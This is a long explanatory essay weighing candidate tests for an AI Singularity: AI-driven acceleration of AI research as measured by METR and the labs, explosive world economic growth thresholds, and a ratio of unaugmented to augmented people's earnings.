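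The economists estimate that the real figure has been about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies could not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude had made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to about 9% a point. The economists think even this is too high, because the staff probably overestimated their gain and labour is only part of what research needs.

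This calculation, the most careful available, implies that AI wasn't accelerating itself unaided over those months. But the result depends heavily on the return on research. With the highest estimate in the table, 2.1, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so 9% is enough. With 0.8, it rises to about 18%. The paper describes the calibration as very rough and says the gain per point is probably rising.

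### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, uses a simpler test: a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress that is attributable to AI. This is closer to a usable criterion than anything Good or Vinge offered, because it specifies the size of the speed-up and its cause.

METR has since tried to measure the speed-up, working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and publishing its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's version of the ECI, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its broader estimate, reported in Infobae's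 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was a pace about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is a close call. METR attributed about 80% of the 1.9-fold speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. That would make the speed-up from AI alone about 1.7, which is under two. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the report and the policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's own published figures were lower than METR's. According to Zvi, the Opus 5.5 system card (the safety document that comes with a model) had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier, and the Haiku 5.5 card put it at about 1.7. METR's number was higher than the Haiku card's because METR also counted models that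 Anthropic hadn't released.

The baseline also matters. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the improvement. The test also needs to define how long "sustained" is, since one year of fast progress could come from a single discovery.

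A bigger problem is that a twofold speed-up isn't an explosion. If AI doubles the pace of progress once and the pace then stays constant, e is zero and nothing ever becomes infinite. Thirteen years at double speed, to the end of 2039, would bring as much progress as twenty-six years at the old rate. Whether that transforms human affairs depends on what those twenty-six years would have held. In an explosion, the speed-up itself keeps growing, from twofold to fourfold to eightfold, so a better criterion would require several measurements in a row, each higher than the last.

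### How much of the work AI does

Counting the work that AI does is easier than measuring how much it speeds up progress. Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic had its own models make these ratings. By the company's figures, which therandomarchivist repeats in *2027*, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the tasks.

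An index like this could reach 100% without an intelligence explosion. AI might take over tedious tasks while the few that limit progress stay with people, or the laboratory's pace might depend on its experiments rather than its researchers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that AI doing a growing share of the work doesn't by itself demonstrate sustained improvement.

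Google seems to be a real example. According to a Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the working code at Google DeepMind, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement. Yet in its safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon, DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Its index of model improvement had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, and the difference was not statistically significant. The newer rate is still 1.3 times the earlier one, which is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, and a real effect of that size could easily go undetected in a few months of data. DeepMind also relied on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

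Counts of code have the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, ran that figure through several standard economic models, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. In all of them, a researcher's total output had more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' productivity doesn't double a company's rate of progress when it also needs chips. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model in October rated themselves about twelve times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

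OpenAI's system card of 17 November, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's first externally released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Like the exams, this threshold measures what a model can do, and an OpenAI model could meet it well before or well after the company's research sped up.

### METR's time horizons

A measure that outsiders can follow over several years would be better, and METR's time horizon is the best known. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR estimated it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In the spring, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.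 The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days when measured only from 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

Even a doubling time of 89 days is exponential growth, with e at zero. An explosion would require the doubling time to keep shrinking, and the later estimates don't show that. The change of pace also came too early for AI doing research to explain most of it. Tools like Claude Code, which let AI write and edit software by itself, only appeared in early 2025. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and laboratories have concentrated their training. It found none in the fourth, for which data was limited. A new way of training models would explain this pattern, so a bet that "AI progress doubles its pace" would have paid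 out even without a feedback loop.

METR also considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. In principle, a system that could do any job a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, even if it had improved at an ordinary pace.

The technology writer Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Zvi, who expects an explosion soon, concedes that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one jump, at Mythos. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. If so, the believers were using data that the sceptics had no way of getting.

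### What the loop would speed up

Even if AI research keeps accelerating itself, it might only produce AI that is better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which have value in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind, so the result could be many mathematical proofs and faster software but slow progress on messier problems. The test would then give a false positive. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, similarly argues that automating AI research is not enough for superintelligence.

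The test could also give a false negative. People might reach superintelligence by steadily adding chips and data, with AI's help but without self-sustaining acceleration. Or acceleration might sustain itself only across the industry as a whole, with each laboratory learning from the others' results. No single company's figures would then meet the condition, so an arbiter who looked only at Anthropic would miss it.

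### Who could check it

Almost all the evidence in this dispute comes from companies that have an interest in the answer. A laboratory that wants investors has reason to report fast progress, and Anthropic is preparing to list its shares. Laboratories also have reason to conclude that they haven't reached a threshold if their own rules would impose burdens on them once they did. In May 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the staff survey was too small and its questions were too coarse. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that was not public.

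The autumn investigation was an improvement because METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR also said it had seen no sign of bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it wasn't confident of this. Readers can't check that claim because the analysis of bottlenecks is redacted. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

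That worry is reasonable, and it will grow as the stakes rise. A bet that depends on this test would therefore have to name an auditor with access to every large laboratory, and both sides would have to accept the auditor's verdict even though they might never see the evidence for it. They would also need a rule for what happens if a company stops cooperating in, say, 2034.

Some of the missing data should be less sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues ask the laboratories to report how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they split research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produced. They also want a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises productivity. A company could run one by giving its newest model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams and last year's model to the rest. Comparing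 their results would give much better evidence than polling the staff. But half the researchers would have to use the worse model for months while the laboratory competed with its rivals.

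## Explosive economic growth as the test

Anyone can check how fast the world economy is growing without access to an AI laboratory. Statistical offices publish each country's output, and the International Monetary Fund combines the figures into a world total. This work doesn't depend on AI companies' cooperation. Developers also can't train a model to score well on world output, as they can with a benchmark.

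Growth is also close to what people mean by a transformation of human affairs. If machines did most of the world's thinking, people should produce far more than they do now. In the historical record, the time output took to double fell sharply with both farming and industry, the two earlier changes that most resemble a Singularity.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found three long periods, or growth modes, in which output doubled at a roughly steady rate, with comparatively quick changes between them. The table gives the rounded doubling times he used later and shows what another speed-up of the same size would mean.

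| Mode | Time for output to double | Growth a year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | 0.0003% | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 0.08% | 280-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | 60-fold |
| A possible new mode | 20 days to 3 months | 1,500% or more | 60-fold to 280-fold |

Hanson called this weak evidence that a new mode might appear within a century. Two transitions are not much to generalise from. The early figures also depend on guesses about population and living standards, because nobody recorded output for most of those two million years.

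Neither the transition to farming nor the transition to industry would have passed a modern growth test. Farming raised economic growth to less than 0.1% a year, and industry has never raised world output by 15% in a single year. They count as transitions because each made growth many times faster. A new transition that sped growth up only fivefold, far less than either of those did, would push it above 15% a year.

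### The population curve that reached infinity

The physicist Heinz von Foerster had earlier found a different pattern in the human past. With Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, he fitted an equation to two thousand years of population estimates and published it in *Science* in November 1960:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. As t approaches 13 November 2026, the bracket shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. The equation has the same form as the model of self-accelerating AI with e at about one, so the growth rate rises roughly in proportion to the population. One explanation is that more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people.

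The equation's estimates were too low at first. Its figure for 1975, fifteen years on, was 3.6 billion people, when there were about 4.1 billion. By 2000 it was too high, at 6.9 billion against an actual 6.2 billion. Its figure for the start of 2020 was 27 billion, more than three times the true number. When the day itself came, the world had a little over eight billion people.

The loop had broken at its last step. As people became richer they had fewer children, so extra food and income stopped turning into extra people. World population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. This was hard to foresee from the world totals, although births had already fallen in much of Europe. A curve fitted to the totals could show that population growth had sped up, but not whether the cause would last.

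People who expect explosive growth think AI could restore the feedback loop between output and research. Economic output can fund chips and robots, which can do research and produce more output, and a company can order more chips much faster than a population can grow.

Von Foerster's curve and Hanson's modes fit much of the same past, but the slowdown since the 1960s is strong evidence against von Foerster's curve, which implies that growth should have kept speeding up. In Hanson's model, growth stays roughly steady until a new mode begins, so decades of ordinary growth are almost no evidence about whether one will begin in 2035.

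### Finney's doubt about growth figures

Hanson had already proposed world output as the measure in September 1998, during the mailing-list debate about Vinge. In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that growth had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on growth.

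Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, replied that the world might still have had too little computing power for it to matter. He expected computers to overtake the combined power of human brains within a few decades and eventually exceed it by a factor of billions. He also doubted that growth would be the right measure, because old equipment and human conservatism might keep society from adopting new ideas nearly as fast as laboratories produced them. He imagined a "social shear" between people who rushed ahead and people who hung back.

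Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than anyone could implement, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long limited growth. He also estimated that if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its usual pace, output would double about every two years. He wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge. It amounts to growth of about 41% a year, which is above every threshold for explosive growth in common use today.

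Low growth in Finney's scenario isn't necessarily a false negative, because the new ideas haven't yet transformed a society that leaves most of them unused.

### Choosing a threshold

The lowest of the usual thresholds is 15% growth in a year. The Forecasting Research Institute used it in a 2022 tournament. According to Hadshar, the tournament's wording required world output in some year, after inflation, to exceed 115% of the highest output in any earlier full year. Output is compared with the earlier peak so that recoveries don't count. If a war cut output by 12% and output then grew by 15%, it would be only about 1% above the peak.

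Ordinary development also couldn't explain 15 percent growth for the world as a whole. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu points out that many countries have had double-digit growth while catching up with richer ones. They could build factories and roads quickly because they already knew what to build. But the leading economies have no one to copy, so the world would need some new cause to grow that fast.

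The 30% threshold is roughly ten times the world's usual growth. Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* uses the same multiple for the leading economies, which would mean growth of about 20%. A factor of ten is arbitrary, but it is large enough to distinguish explosive growth from a good decade.

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed using a four-year doubling of world output to distinguish a gradual AI takeoff from a sudden one. In a gradual takeoff, output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The four-year test requires average growth of 19% a year. One freak year won't trigger it, but it is slow to register faster growth. The last period that could count before 2040 runs from 2035 to 2039. If the world grew by 3.5% in 2036 and 2037 and by 30% in 2038 and 2039, it would pass both of the yearly tests but fail the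 four-year test, because output would have risen by only 81%.

| Growth a year | Time for output to double | Output after 13 years, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 20 years | 1.6 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 6 times |
| 19% | 4 years | 9.5 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 30 times |

The last column follows advice from the economists Moll and Imas (2026), who suggest in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that people first ask how much richer they expect to be in fifteen years, and only then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, people would be ten times as rich after fifteen years and a hundred times as rich after thirty.

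The test should also use world output, because single countries can pass for reasons unrelated to a Singularity. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 because oil companies were opening new offshore fields. Ireland reported growth of 26% in 2015, largely because multinationals had moved legal ownership of intellectual property there.

### Growth today and Nordhaus's six tests

Economic growth is far below all of these thresholds. In May, Fortune (2026) put global growth at 3.5% and reported that Bank of America could see only a 0.1% effect from AI. According to the newsletter article *AI's phony war?*, the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project American growth of less than 2% a year for the next decade.

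Past inventions give little reason to expect a jump in growth. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years (Jones 2026, *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*). Electricity, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that time.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear before growth itself sped up. The model in his 2021 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, depends on how easily firms can replace other inputs, such as labour, with computers and software. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, capital takes a growing share of income as it becomes cheaper and more plentiful, and growth speeds up.

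*Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson's post on the paper, describes a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10% more productive each year. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes. The acceleration is slow at first because the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises only with the 0.2 power of effective capital per worker (0.2 is 1 − 1/1.25). If capital started with 40% of income and effective capital per worker grew by 12% a year, capital would have about 57% after thirty years.

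Nordhaus derived six signs from the model and checked them against mostly American data that ended in the 2010s. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the results.

| What should happen as a Singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It was rising by about half a point a year, so it would need roughly a century |
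| Capital goods become cheaper at an increasing rate | Outside computing, prices were falling slowly |
| Capital grows faster than output | It was growing more slowly than output |
| Computers and software become most of the capital stock | Their share was rising, but would need more than a century |
| Wages rise faster and faster | Wage growth was slowing |

Four of the six signs pointed the wrong way, and the other two were moving too slowly for a Singularity before 2100.

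Productivity growth would probably still fail the test. The article *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije* in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo* puts American productivity growth at 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, compared with about 3% a year in the computer boom around 2000. A San Francisco Fed measure, adjusted for how intensively people and machines are used, rose only 0.2% over the year. The share of computers and software in the capital stock has probably risen faster since Nordhaus's data ended, given how much companies are spending on data centres.

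The results are good evidence that no Singularity of the gradual kind Nordhaus modelled was under way, but much weaker evidence about 2035. He extended two of the trends in straight lines, although his model predicts that they will curve upwards, and he held the pace of innovation fixed. An intelligence explosion would change that pace, so most of the six signs might appear only after the explosion had begun.

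### The bottleneck objection

Most economists who doubt explosive growth accept that AI will become very good at some things, but doubt that this will speed up everything else. In *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026), the Oxford economist Ian Goldin supposes that AI doubles productivity in manufacturing, law and banking. These make up about a fifth of the American and British economies, so total output would rise by 20%. Spread over ten years, that would add less than two percentage points to annual growth.

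Even this estimate is too high, because Goldin's calculation values the extra output at today's prices. Doubling the number of legal contracts doesn't double their value if the number of houses for sale stays the same. Jones calls the slow parts of the economy "weak links" because they limit total output.

To see how much weak links matter, divide the economy into 100 equally important tasks, each of which produces one unit at first. Let x₁ be the output of the first task, and so on, and let total output be

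Y = 100 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀₀)

Y starts at 1. Doubling the output of 20 tasks raises it by only 11%, to 100/90. If AI did those 20 tasks in unlimited quantities for free, Y would reach 100/80, or 1.25, and no further improvement in them would help. But if the displaced workers moved to the other 80 tasks, each of those would have 1.25 times as many workers, and Y would rise to 1.56.

| Tasks that AI does without limit | Total output if displaced workers stay idle | Total output if they all move | Average growth over 13 years |
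|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.7% or 3.5% a year |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.5% or 11% |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 19% or 43% |

For economic growth to average 15% a year from 2027 to 2039, AI would have to take over about 60% of tasks if every displaced worker moved to other tasks, and 84% if none did. The true figure depends on how well abundant output from some tasks can make up for scarce output from others, and the formula assumes it does so rather poorly.

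Epoch AI finds faster growth in GATE, its simulation of AI automation. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, although reaching the strict threshold of 30% growth requires automating 50–70% of them. Some of the difference comes from how quickly automation happens. In the simple model above, automating 30% of tasks doubles output if the displaced workers move to other tasks. Output then grows 27% a year if the automation takes three years and 6% a year if it takes thirteen. In GATE, a richer economy can also buy more computing power, which then automates further tasks.

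A burst of growth from automation could end once the automation is complete. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inventions like the light bulb, which raised output per hour and then stopped adding to growth, from inventions like the microscope, which had longer-lasting effects because it made research itself more productive. Either kind could push growth past 15% for one year, so meeting a one-year threshold wouldn't show that the growth will last.

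### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas say they are extremely bullish about AI's capabilities. They nevertheless consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next ten to fifteen years, think 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, and have bet on American growth staying below 15% a year through 2033. In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

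- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes, instead of shifting to personal services, scarce land and whatever else machines can't supply.
- Someone can afford the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research so well that technology itself advances explosively.

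If these five assumptions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be 17%. But they aren't independent, because AI that can automate research is also more likely to automate offices and, through better robots, building sites. The last assumption may not be necessary for a short burst of growth, since Moll and Imas accept that a textbook model can produce one just by replacing labour with capital.

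If machines can do every task, including making more machines, the growth rate is the share of output that people invest times the yearly output from each dollar of capital, minus the rate at which capital wears out. If people invest 25%, a dollar of capital yields 33 cents a year and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth is only about 3%. If a dollar of capital instead yields a dollar a year and 10% wears out, growth is 15%. Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if the machines also pay for themselves quickly, and factories and power stations usually take much longer than a year to do so.

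*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Anthropic's economists (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), gives the most detailed recent scenario of very fast growth. In its extreme case, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and American output grows by 15% a year. In its modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that American output in the extreme case would be $44.4 trillion in 2030, about a third higher than without AI.

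These are scenarios rather than predictions, and Anthropic has an interest in people taking the extreme one seriously. Jones, who has worked for the company since June 2026, wrote in his own essay that growth might eventually exceed 5% a year if AI removed nearly all the weak links. Even the extreme case would not pass a test based on world growth in 2030, because the United States produces only about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If the US economy grew by 15% and the rest of the world by 3.5%, world output would grow by about 6.4%.

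Moll and Imas seem to doubt explosive growth for reasons other than underestimating AI. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that sceptics and believers may differ in their starting beliefs about growth rather than in their views on AI. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady growth will want strong evidence before expecting a break from it. Besiroglu starts from the last ten thousand years, in which growth has already sped up greatly twice.

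### Quiggin's knife-edge

A sector can grow enormously and still eventually add little to total growth, if its prices fall faster than the quantity people buy rises. In October 2026 the economist John Quiggin noticed that his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book had already covered much of the dispute over Moll and Imas's article, and he republished the review as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026).

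The argument in *Singularity draft review* (2005), signed John Q, concerns the elasticity of demand for computation, or how strongly the amount people buy responds to price. If the elasticity is one, halving the price doubles the amount they buy and total spending stays the same. If it is above one, spending rises as the price falls, and computing becomes a larger share of the economy. If it is below one, spending falls and computing ends up almost free, but people use it for much the same things as before.

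Suppose computing has 1% of total spending, its price halves every year, and spending on everything else stays constant. With the chained method that American statisticians use, which keeps updating the prices, computing adds this much to growth:

| Elasticity of demand | In the first year | In the sixth year | In the eleventh year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 points | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
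| 1.5 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 35 |

Quiggin calls this a knife-edge because steady growth continues only if the elasticity is very close to one, and in 2005 he thought it was slightly higher. He was unconvinced that the Singularity was near, but he wouldn't rule out unprecedented growth. Communications was already an example of what could happen, since technical progress there jumped from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% when the sector went digital around 1990.

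Quiggin (2026) applies the question to AI in *the singularity and the knife-edge*. The price of AI computation is falling fast and demand is rising fast, but he isn't sure that demand will rise fast enough to repay the money going into data centres. He finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. The elasticity could also change. People may want only so much computer code, but a machine that could run a company or care for the elderly would open up much larger markets.

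The prices statisticians use also matter for a bet on growth. In the case with an elasticity of 0.5, starting in 2026, people would use about 90 times as much computing by 2039. Measured at 2026 prices, total output would appear to grow by 16% in 2039, while the chained method would show almost no growth. American statisticians switched to chained figures in 1996, partly because computers were distorting the old ones, but some countries still use the prices of a fixed base year.

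### Gains that GDP misses

GDP mainly counts things people pay for. If a free AI service replaces a doctor's visit that cost $100, the patient is better off, but the $100 disappears from spending on medicine. Statisticians could treat this as a fall in the price of medical advice, but they would have to decide whether the free advice was as good. A growth test could therefore miss a good deal of progress.

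A Singularity would probably be visible in official growth figures. In 1996 a commission chaired by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the American consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 points a year, largely because it accounted poorly for new and better products. For true growth of 15% to look like 4%, the error would have to be ten times as large. That isn't impossible in a world full of free superhuman advice, but people would still buy houses, food and transport, and if machines were making these much more cheaply, the ordinary figures should show it.

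GDP can also exaggerate progress. Spending on data centres counts as output during construction, even if the owners never find enough customers. Goldin puts the whole AI build-out at $2.4 trillion and expects a crash.

People may also choose not to produce as much as they could. *AI anxiety* notes that richer societies have tended to take more leisure, with shorter weeks and earlier retirement. If AI made an hour of work four times as productive and people cut their working week from five days to two and a half, output would only double. Over the thirteen years to the end of 2039, that is growth of 5.5% a year.

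## Falling relative earnings as the test

Under a test based on relative earnings, a Singularity has happened when unaugmented people earn less than a small fraction, say 1%, of what augmented people earn. The test measures how gains are distributed, which matters because world output could rise thirtyfold while most people gained nothing.

In a competitive market, employers pay roughly what one more worker adds to the business. If an unaugmented accountant earns a hundredth as much as an augmented one, clients value one augmented accountant as much as a hundred ordinary ones. The ratio of their earnings should show whether ordinary people still matter economically, and calculating it doesn't require measuring intelligence. Tax offices already collect most of the data. Inflation affects both groups' pay, so it largely cancels out, whereas a growth test depends on how statisticians measure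 prices.

The test also works if superhuman intelligence comes from enhanced people, a possibility Vinge raised that tests of AI don't cover. Finney's "social shear" might show up earlier in the pay of those who hung back than in world output.

The writer Calum Chace's "economic singularity" is a similar idea. *Disbelieve, accept, resist, steer, simplify, or enhance* (2024) describes it as a change from a world where most people expect to earn money from paid work to one where most can't earn enough from it. That test is absolute because it depends on whether pay is enough to live on. The earnings ratio is relative, so it can fall below 1% while everybody's pay rises, or stay at 50% while everybody's pay collapses.

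### Defining the ratio

For a given population, the earnings ratio in year t is

R(t) = median earnings of unaugmented people in year t / median earnings of augmented people in year t

The test is met if R(t) stays below a threshold θ, here 1%, for d consecutive years. Each part of this rule requires a choice.

Using the mean instead of the median can reverse the result. Suppose 1,000 people have implants, and 900 of them earn $60,000, the same as people without implants, while the other 100 earn $500 million each. The median augmented person earns $60,000, so the ratio is 100%. The mean is about $50 million, which gives a ratio of 0.12%. The median is the better choice because most people with implants earn no more than people without them.

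The rule must also specify whether to count people who don't work. Roughly half of all Americans, including children and retired people, have no job, so a median over everybody would already be close to zero. If the rule counted only people with jobs, AI could put nine in ten unaugmented people out of work and the ratio would still look healthy, as long as the rest earned well, for example as therapists and priests. A reasonable compromise is to count everyone aged 25 to 54, employed or not.

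Whether to count wages or all income depends on what the test is for. Suppose an unaugmented person earns $5,000 in wages and gets $300,000 in dividends from AI companies, while an augmented person earns $1 million in wages and gets the same dividends. The ratio is 0.5% for wages but 23% for all income. In *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, Hanson summarises a 1994 article arguing that if people could copy their minds into computers, the copies would multiply and wages would fall, but total wealth should rise. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) says that humanity might live well off its investments in an AI economy, but that competition between AIs is unlikely to lead there by default.

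Wages are the right measure of whether ordinary people's work matters, because shares pay dividends whether or not their owner can do anything useful. But the rule should also count shares that people receive for their work, since some company founders take a salary of one dollar and become rich through their shares.

Comparing people in different countries would make the test almost meaningless. Burundi's output per person is a few hundred dollars a year at market exchange rates, compared with more than $80,000 in the United States. That is under 1% of the US figure, or about 1% after adjusting for Burundi's lower prices. If the first augmented people were Americans on ordinary American pay, comparing them with unaugmented Burundians could satisfy the test even if the technology had no effect.

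Large gaps also exist within countries. Players in America's National Basketball Association earn about $12 million a year on average. A typical full-time American worker earns about $60,000, or 0.5% as much. Typical workers earn roughly 0.3% as much as the heads of the largest American companies. Gaps between large occupations are much smaller. A fast-food cook earns roughly a tenth as much as a surgeon.

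If the basketball league gave every player an implant that slightly improved his sleep, the ratio would be 0.5% and the world would pass the test, even though the players earned just as much before the implants. The rule therefore needs a minimum number of augmented people, perhaps 1% of the workforce, and evidence that augmentation raised their pay.

The 1% threshold is as arbitrary as the growth thresholds, but it is hard to meet. If the two groups start 2027 with equal pay, the ratio of augmented pay to other pay has to grow by about 43% a year for other pay to fall to 1% of augmented pay by the start of 2040. A 10% threshold would require growth of about 19% a year.

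Pay can also recover after a collapse, so one bad year shouldn't be enough to meet the test. Requiring three years in a row would filter out brief shocks, but then a ratio that first fell below 1% in 2038 could not meet the test before 2040.

### Who counts as augmented

If people count as augmented when technology takes them well beyond the natural human range, almost everybody might qualify. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* points out that giving someone a pencil and paper is an easy way to produce greater-than-human intelligence. That person can then multiply ten-digit numbers, which is very hard for an unaided human.

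| What makes someone augmented | Who would count in 2026 | What the ratio would be |
|---|---|---|
| A brain implant | Mostly people with Parkinson's disease, and a few with paralysis | Probably above 100%, since illness keeps many of them from working |
| A drug that improves attention | Anyone who drinks coffee, unless the rule names stronger drugs | Close to 100% |
| A subscription to an AI model | Tens of millions of people, or hundreds of millions with free accounts | Somewhat below 100%, partly because well-paid people are more likely to subscribe |
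| Beating every unaided person at some mental task | Almost anyone with a calculator | Hard to calculate, with few unaugmented people left |

Manifold's *Will 25% of EU citizens be cognitively augmented humans by 2040?* defines augmented humans as people whose thinking surpasses the unenhanced human mind "without reliance on apparatus introducing latency or demanding intricate human mediation". Brain–computer interfaces count, as would an arithmetic unit wired into the brain, but a chatbot on a phone presumably doesn't. In April 2025 this small play-money market stood at 19%.

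Delay is an odd criterion, because an employer is unlikely to care whether an answer comes immediately from an implant or half a second later from glasses. The question also relies on a "scientific or medical consensus" without naming anyone who would decide whether one exists.

A better test would be whether the person and the technology together do much better than either alone. For some years after computers beat the best chess players, a person with a chess program could often beat the program alone. That person was an augmented player. Programs have since become so strong that human advice hardly helps, so someone who enters a program's moves today is closer to a clerk than an augmented player.

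An experimenter could test this by giving the same work to people, to AI, and to people with AI. Someone is augmented if they and the AI together do far better than either alone over a wide range of valuable work. An AI subscriber might meet this standard in 2028 and fail it in 2035, with no change in their own abilities, because by then the AI does the work about as well without them.

### Worked cases

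Here is what the ratio gives in five possible worlds.

| World | Typical unaugmented pay | Typical augmented pay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand people are augmented and little else has changed | $60,000 | $50 million | 0.12% |
| AI does all research and nobody is augmented | $60,000 | – | Undefined |
| Everybody is augmented | – | $500,000 | Undefined |
| Everybody is richer | $300,000 | $40 million | 0.75% |
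| Ordinary pay has collapsed | $6,000 | $300,000 | 2% |

The thousand augmented people together earn $50 billion. If they live in the United States, where some 170 million other workers earn about $10 trillion, they get about 0.5% of all pay. If they all retired tomorrow, most Americans wouldn't notice. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* expected something like this, with a small group moving "beyond view" while most of humanity was barely aware of it. He counted that as a Singularity, but anyone who thinks a Singularity must transform human affairs would call it a false positive.

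This case also shows a problem with using pay to measure who matters. Pay reflects what one more worker adds, not what all the workers add together. Farm workers earn little because plenty of people can do the job, but if they all stopped, the augmented thousand would go hungry with everyone else. Even at a ratio of 0.12%, ordinary people could still be doing almost all the work that keeps society going.

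If AI does all research and nobody is augmented, there are no augmented people's earnings to use as the ratio's denominator. The test would therefore not detect what could be the purest form of Good's intelligence explosion. An arbiter cannot fix this by treating the AI as an augmented person, because the money it makes goes to its owners.

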